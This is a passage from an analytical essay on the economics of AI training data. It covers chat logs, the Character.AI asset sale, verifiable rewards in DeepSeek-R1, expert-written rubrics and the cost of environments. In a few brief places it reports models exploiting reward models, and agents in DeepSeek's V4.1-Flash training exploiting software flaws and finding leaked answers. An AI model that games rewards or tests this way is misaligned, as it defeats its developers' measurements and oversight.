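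Business customers are the main exception. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or API by default, although API customers can choose to share theirs. Anthropic's new terms don't cover its business, government and education products or its API. Google doesn't train on Gemini data from employer-managed accounts unless the settings change, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*. Developers therefore get the least feedback from many of the organisations that use chat models for legal, financial and engineering work, where a small gain in reliability may be worth the most. They have to buy much of the data for this kind of work from experts.

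### Character.AI's chats as an asset

Users' chats on Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional and companion characters, went up for sale in late 2026 as part of its bankruptcy. On 16 November, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million contract to buy the platform, and the contract served as the opening bid for an auction in December. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal required a court order transferring chats and account data without any further consent.

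A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats covered subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and came with users' profiles and IP addresses. The proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with this data, although Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

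Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for Character.ai's apps, brand, models and other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using it. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. It still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

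Even if the models and brand were worth nothing, the price comes to less than $2 for each of the roughly 19 million adult US accounts. Lambert prices a single human comparison at $1 or more. The sale was forced and carried legal risks, and romantic or fictional role-play may be of little use for training a general assistant. Still, nobody offered a price high enough to suggest that a large archive of chats could put its owner ahead.

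### Open collections of chats

Newcomers without users can get some of the same data from public datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the researchers behind Chatbot Arena released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models. WildChat, released in 2024, contains another million from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT.

These collections are most useful as a source of realistic prompts. A developer can give the prompts to its own model and have people or an AI judge assess the answers. Most of the conversations have no ratings, and the answers in them come from models that are now years old. The participants may also differ from a typical product's customers. The collections are also tiny compared with what a large service can record. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week, the service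 would have recorded a million conversations about every 20 minutes.

### Whether the most popular developers have led

If user data greatly improved models, and better models then attracted more users, the companies with the most users should have pulled steadily ahead. OpenAI fits that pattern best, since ChatGPT was both very popular and among the strongest models for much of 2023 and 2024. But a better model attracts users whether or not their data improves it, so this doesn't show whether the popularity or the quality came first.

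Meta's large user base did not give it a leading chat model. By late 2024 it could offer its assistant to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and train on most of their conversations with it. Yet the version of Llama 4 that developers could download in April 2025 ranked only about 32nd on Arena. Continually collecting judgements did make Meta's social chatbots more engaging, which suggests that user data helps most with the behaviour a company measures.

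Claude already had a reputation for excellent code before Anthropic changed its consumer terms, which gave it access to more conversations. Soon after the change, from late 2025, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation, larger-scale reinforcement learning, at least as well as it fits the loop.

Cursor's progress has other causes too. The company attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, harder RL environments and new learning methods. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked on an index of coding agents below GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting but above GPT-5.5 at lower settings. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. A popular product can thus support a competitive model, but Cursor built this one on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

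A developer could test whether more user feedback makes a better model, the first half of the loop, by training copies of one model on 1%, 10% and 100% of its feedback, and another copy on an equal budget of commissioned comparisons. People who don't use the product would judge the results blind, with time to check facts. If the 10% copy did as well as the 100% copy, a rival with a tenth of the users would already have enough feedback. To test whether a better model attracts new users, the second half, the developer could release the improved model in some randomly chosen cities several months before others and count the new customers in each. The loop needs both effects to be large, and A/B tests like Cursor's measure only how existing users respond to a better model.

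## Whether expert-written tasks have replaced comparisons as the scarce data

Expert-written tasks and automatic checks have largely replaced comparisons for teaching models to do difficult work. Developers can't train on most of their business customers' conversations, so they pay experts to write tasks like the ones those customers bring. Whether these tasks are scarce depends on the subject. Models can now generate some programming tasks for about a dollar each, but the case for paying experts is stronger in fields such as law, medicine and science.

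### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason without comparisons

Mathematics and code came first because software can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek began by training an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. DeepSeek rewarded the model equally for a correct final answer, or code that passed its tests, and for marking clearly where the reasoning ended and the answer began. It did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

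The model tried each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. These scores come from an answer key instead of the human judge used in RLHF.

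R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternatives. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It concluded that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power mattered more than large-scale human annotation. People still wrote many of the questions and answers, but DeepSeek didn't need anyone to judge the model's attempts.

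R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model performed poorly outside reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further instruction tuning. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because using them for longer risked over-optimisation. DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on the 66,000 comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 had judged.

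| Test (%) | R1-Zero | R1 before the last round | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last round added less than two points in mathematics and 25 points on AlpacaEval. Some of the preference gain may not carry over to other graders, since language models score both preference tests and DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format. Even so, the table shows that by early 2025 models learned reasoning from automatic checks, and a short final stage of preference training made their answers more appealing.

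### Grading work that has no answer key

A legal memo can't be checked like a sum, but an expert can list what a good one must contain. Foody's talk for Sequoia Capital includes a task about an oil-tanker company's maximum liability under a petroleum law. A task of this kind goes through several stages:

1. An expert, with help from a model, creates the case documents, and engineers load them into copies of office software.
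2. The expert writes the question and a reference solution.
3. The expert turns the solution into a rubric and gives each criterion a weight.
4. The model in training attempts the task many times, and a judge model checks each attempt against the rubric.
5. The training algorithm makes the attempts with above-average scores more probable.

Undesirable features can have negative weights. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attempt earns the weight of each desired criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each undesirable feature it avoids. Dividing this sum by the total absolute value of all the weights gives a reward between 0 and 1. The rubric below is an invented example for the liability task.

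| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum liability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies the clause that limits it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cites the documents used | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Relies on an outdated draft contract | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Reward** | | 11/12 = 0.92 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

If these were the only three attempts, their advantages would be 1.40, −0.56 and −0.84. A comparison of A with B would record only that A was better, whereas the rubric also records why. However, a carelessly weighted rubric could teach a model that trying is no better than giving up, since attempt B, without its citation, would score the same as an empty answer.

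Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether people need to write the rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the versions trained with rubrics, a judge model used the criteria to give each answer one overall rating.

| Basis for the reward | Score on HealthBench (%) |
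|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The model-written rubrics did about four points better with the reference answer, which made them about as good as the physicians' rubrics. An expert may therefore need to supply only a good answer, which a model can turn into criteria. The researchers worked at Scale AI, so this result is somewhat against their employer's interest. The result doesn't refute Foody's point about tasks at the limit of a model's ability, because the rubric writers were much stronger than the model being trained.

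*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model that writes a new rubric for each creative writing request. Answers that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised using these rubrics scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 when it used human-curated rubrics. With an older DeepSeek model, the two kinds of rubric tied.

Surge AI, which like Scale sells expert-written data, has published evidence that such data improves models. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. Training raised the share of criteria the model met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests of instruction following and conversation by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

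DeepSeek has since moved further from human comparisons. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a judge model graded general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models even for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained grades attempts against rubrics and learns to grade better through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says this needed a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" but does not say how many.

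Rubrics also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which rubrics penalised bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. It also cites a study that found combining rubrics with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone.

### What environments contain and cost

A coding environment might contain a software project as it was before someone fixed a bug. A model passes if its changes make the failing tests succeed without breaking the others.

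Developers can build many of these tasks from public code, but most of it is unsuitable. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of under 5%. They also believe some failed startups have found buyers only because their private code could be turned into training tasks.

For V3.2, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks built from problems and fixes on GitHub. It also used 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks that required running code, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. The prompts came from the internet or from models, and DeepSeek does not list any that it commissioned from outside experts.

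Agents that operate websites need a different kind of environment. Vendors hire programmers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 per site and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred would cost $6 million, less than Lambert's estimate of what Meta spent on comparisons for Llama 3.1. More realistic environments combine several programs so that, for instance, a simulated colleague can message the model halfway through a coding task to ask for a change.

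The computing power used on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecast that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars on computing for each task. If so, buying a flawed task to save $100 would waste more money than it saved. Mechanize sells environments and so benefits from this argument, but buyers have similar worries. People in the industry told Epoch AI that a good environment must be hard to cheat, and that it was difficult to produce more environments and tasks without lowering quality.

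### Whether the gains carry over to other work

The best-documented result of training on expert-written professional tasks comes from Mercor, a company that sells such tasks. Its paper *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of about 54 tasks. Single test runs varied by one to three percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

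Mercor also wrote the 480 test tasks, in the same format as the training tasks. None of the simulated companies or prompts appeared in both sets, but the model may have learned the format and grading style as well as professional skills. In Mercor's checks for this, most of the gain remained when the model used a very different set of tools, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Scores on two tests of academic questions did not change significantly.

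The value of the experts' contribution is less clear. Before any training, Mercor raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 22.74% to 28.69% by fixing faulty tools and other problems in the software around it. Mercor concluded that the data mattered more than the training algorithm, but did not report training a copy on the same number of machine-generated tasks. Mercor released its code and model weights, but outsiders would need to buy the tasks to repeat the experiment.

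Research on simpler environments suggests that skills learned in one environment usually carry over in part to others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, but much less than in the one they had trained in, and a few got worse. In its work on V3.2, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve results on three other tests of tool use, but training on its artificial general tasks did.

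*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents learned more general skills in environments that gave them more information to sort through and required more complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent saw also helped. A rival could make such changes cheaply, without hiring an expert. Good transfer in Mercor's tests is therefore not in itself evidence that the professional content was responsible.

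### Reuse, exhaustion and automatic generation

Environments should stay useful longer than comparisons, because a program passes or fails a test regardless of which model wrote it. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models. They also save records of past attempts and use them in other stages of training.

The individual tasks wear out sooner. In a podcast, Mechanize said that developers usually use a task only a couple of times in one training run, because models need variety to learn general skills. A task also stops being useful once a model has mastered it. With pass-or-fail scoring, a group of 16 attempts teaches the model something only if some succeed and some fail. The chance of that is

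1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. It is 81% when p is 90%, but only 15% when p is 99%. Foody's warning about tasks that are too hard applies at the other end of the scale. The same office simulation can outlast many tasks if someone keeps writing harder ones for it.

Better models also find new ways to cheat. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents exploited recently disclosed software flaws and found leaked answers on servers that supplied software packages. An archive of environments is therefore valuable only to a company that maintains it, and DeepSeek rechecks old tasks whenever it reuses them.

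Rivals can obtain the same tasks. The 1,928 tasks in Mercor's experiment were an off-the-shelf product, so several developers could buy them and get the same improvement. Exclusive contracts prevent this for some environments, but they don't stop a rival from generating its own.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash largely on tasks built by AI agents. One agent found a suitable software project and designed a task, and another built the environment and tests. Several more attempted the task while an inspector looked for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for constructing tasks that were difficult and correct. The company used standard training algorithms and credits the generated data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training.

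*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar system that adds requirements when tasks prove too easy. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports generating 105 usable command-line tasks for $113.66, or about $1.08 each. V4.1-Flash solved only 54 of them. The price excludes testing, and the researchers started with existing environments, but a seller of ordinary programming tasks would find it hard to match.

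Generating tasks with a model works best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For V3.2, DeepSeek had a model plan trips under many restrictions, and software could check the plans against them. An earlier DeepSeek model solved only 12% of a sample of the general tasks on its first attempt, so a model can sometimes create useful tasks that it can't reliably solve. This weakens Foody's argument for expert graders on tasks that software can check, but not for judging whether a legal strategy is sound.

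V4.1-Flash's results suggest a similar limit. DeepSeek reports that the model matches leading closed models on several tests of everyday agent work but remains behind much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The model's size may explain part of that gap. DeepSeek's pipeline also drew on work sessions and failure reports from employees and outside partners. Rivals can copy the method more easily than they can obtain those records.

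### What comparisons are still used for

Comparisons remain useful when people can recognise a better answer but can't fully explain what makes it better. DeepSeek warned in its R1 report that it is hard to build a reliable reward for writing, and it used preference training for general helpfulness. Meta was still collecting human judgements in 2025 to make its social chatbots more engaging, and NVIDIA used human preference data for Nemotron Nano 3. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI gives the consumer version of ChatGPT extra training on behaviour, though they don't say whether that training uses comparisons.

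The evidence is more mixed for writing and safety. *Writer-R1* suggests that model-written rubrics can guide creative writing, at least by the paper's own measures of quality. For safety, DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which is simpler data than comparisons. Anthropic's trainers still review Claude's answers, but the company doesn't say what form their judgements take.

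People also compare answers to measure models' progress in expert work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals choose between a model's work and another professional's on tasks such as preparing a tax return, drawn from 44 occupations. They can catch faults that a rubric's author didn't anticipate. A company needs far fewer judgements for such a test than for training a reward model, so this use alone would not make a large archive of comparisons valuable.

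### What spending would show

The visible spending suggests a shift towards expert tasks. Mercor has grown rapidly, and OpenAI's public data summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions experienced professionals but not comparisons. However, no leading developer has published how it divides its data budget, and even those figures could mislead because experts are expensive. If a company bought 10,000 expert tasks at $2,000 each and a million comparisons at $5 each, the tasks would take 80% of the budget even though the company bought 100 times as many comparisons.

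A more useful figure would be the gain from spending an extra $1 million on comparisons, expert-written tasks or machine-generated tasks. To measure it, a developer could train copies of one model with the same compute, giving each copy a different one of the three. People would judge the copies' everyday answers, and specialists who had written none of the training tasks would grade the copies' professional work. If machine-generated tasks improved the model as much as expert-written ones in law or medicine, expert-written tasks would no longer be scarce in those fields either.

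Outsiders could get a rougher answer from prices. If coding tasks became much cheaper while developers kept paying high prices for legal and medical ones, that would suggest expert-written tasks were still scarce only in fields where checking the work takes an expert.
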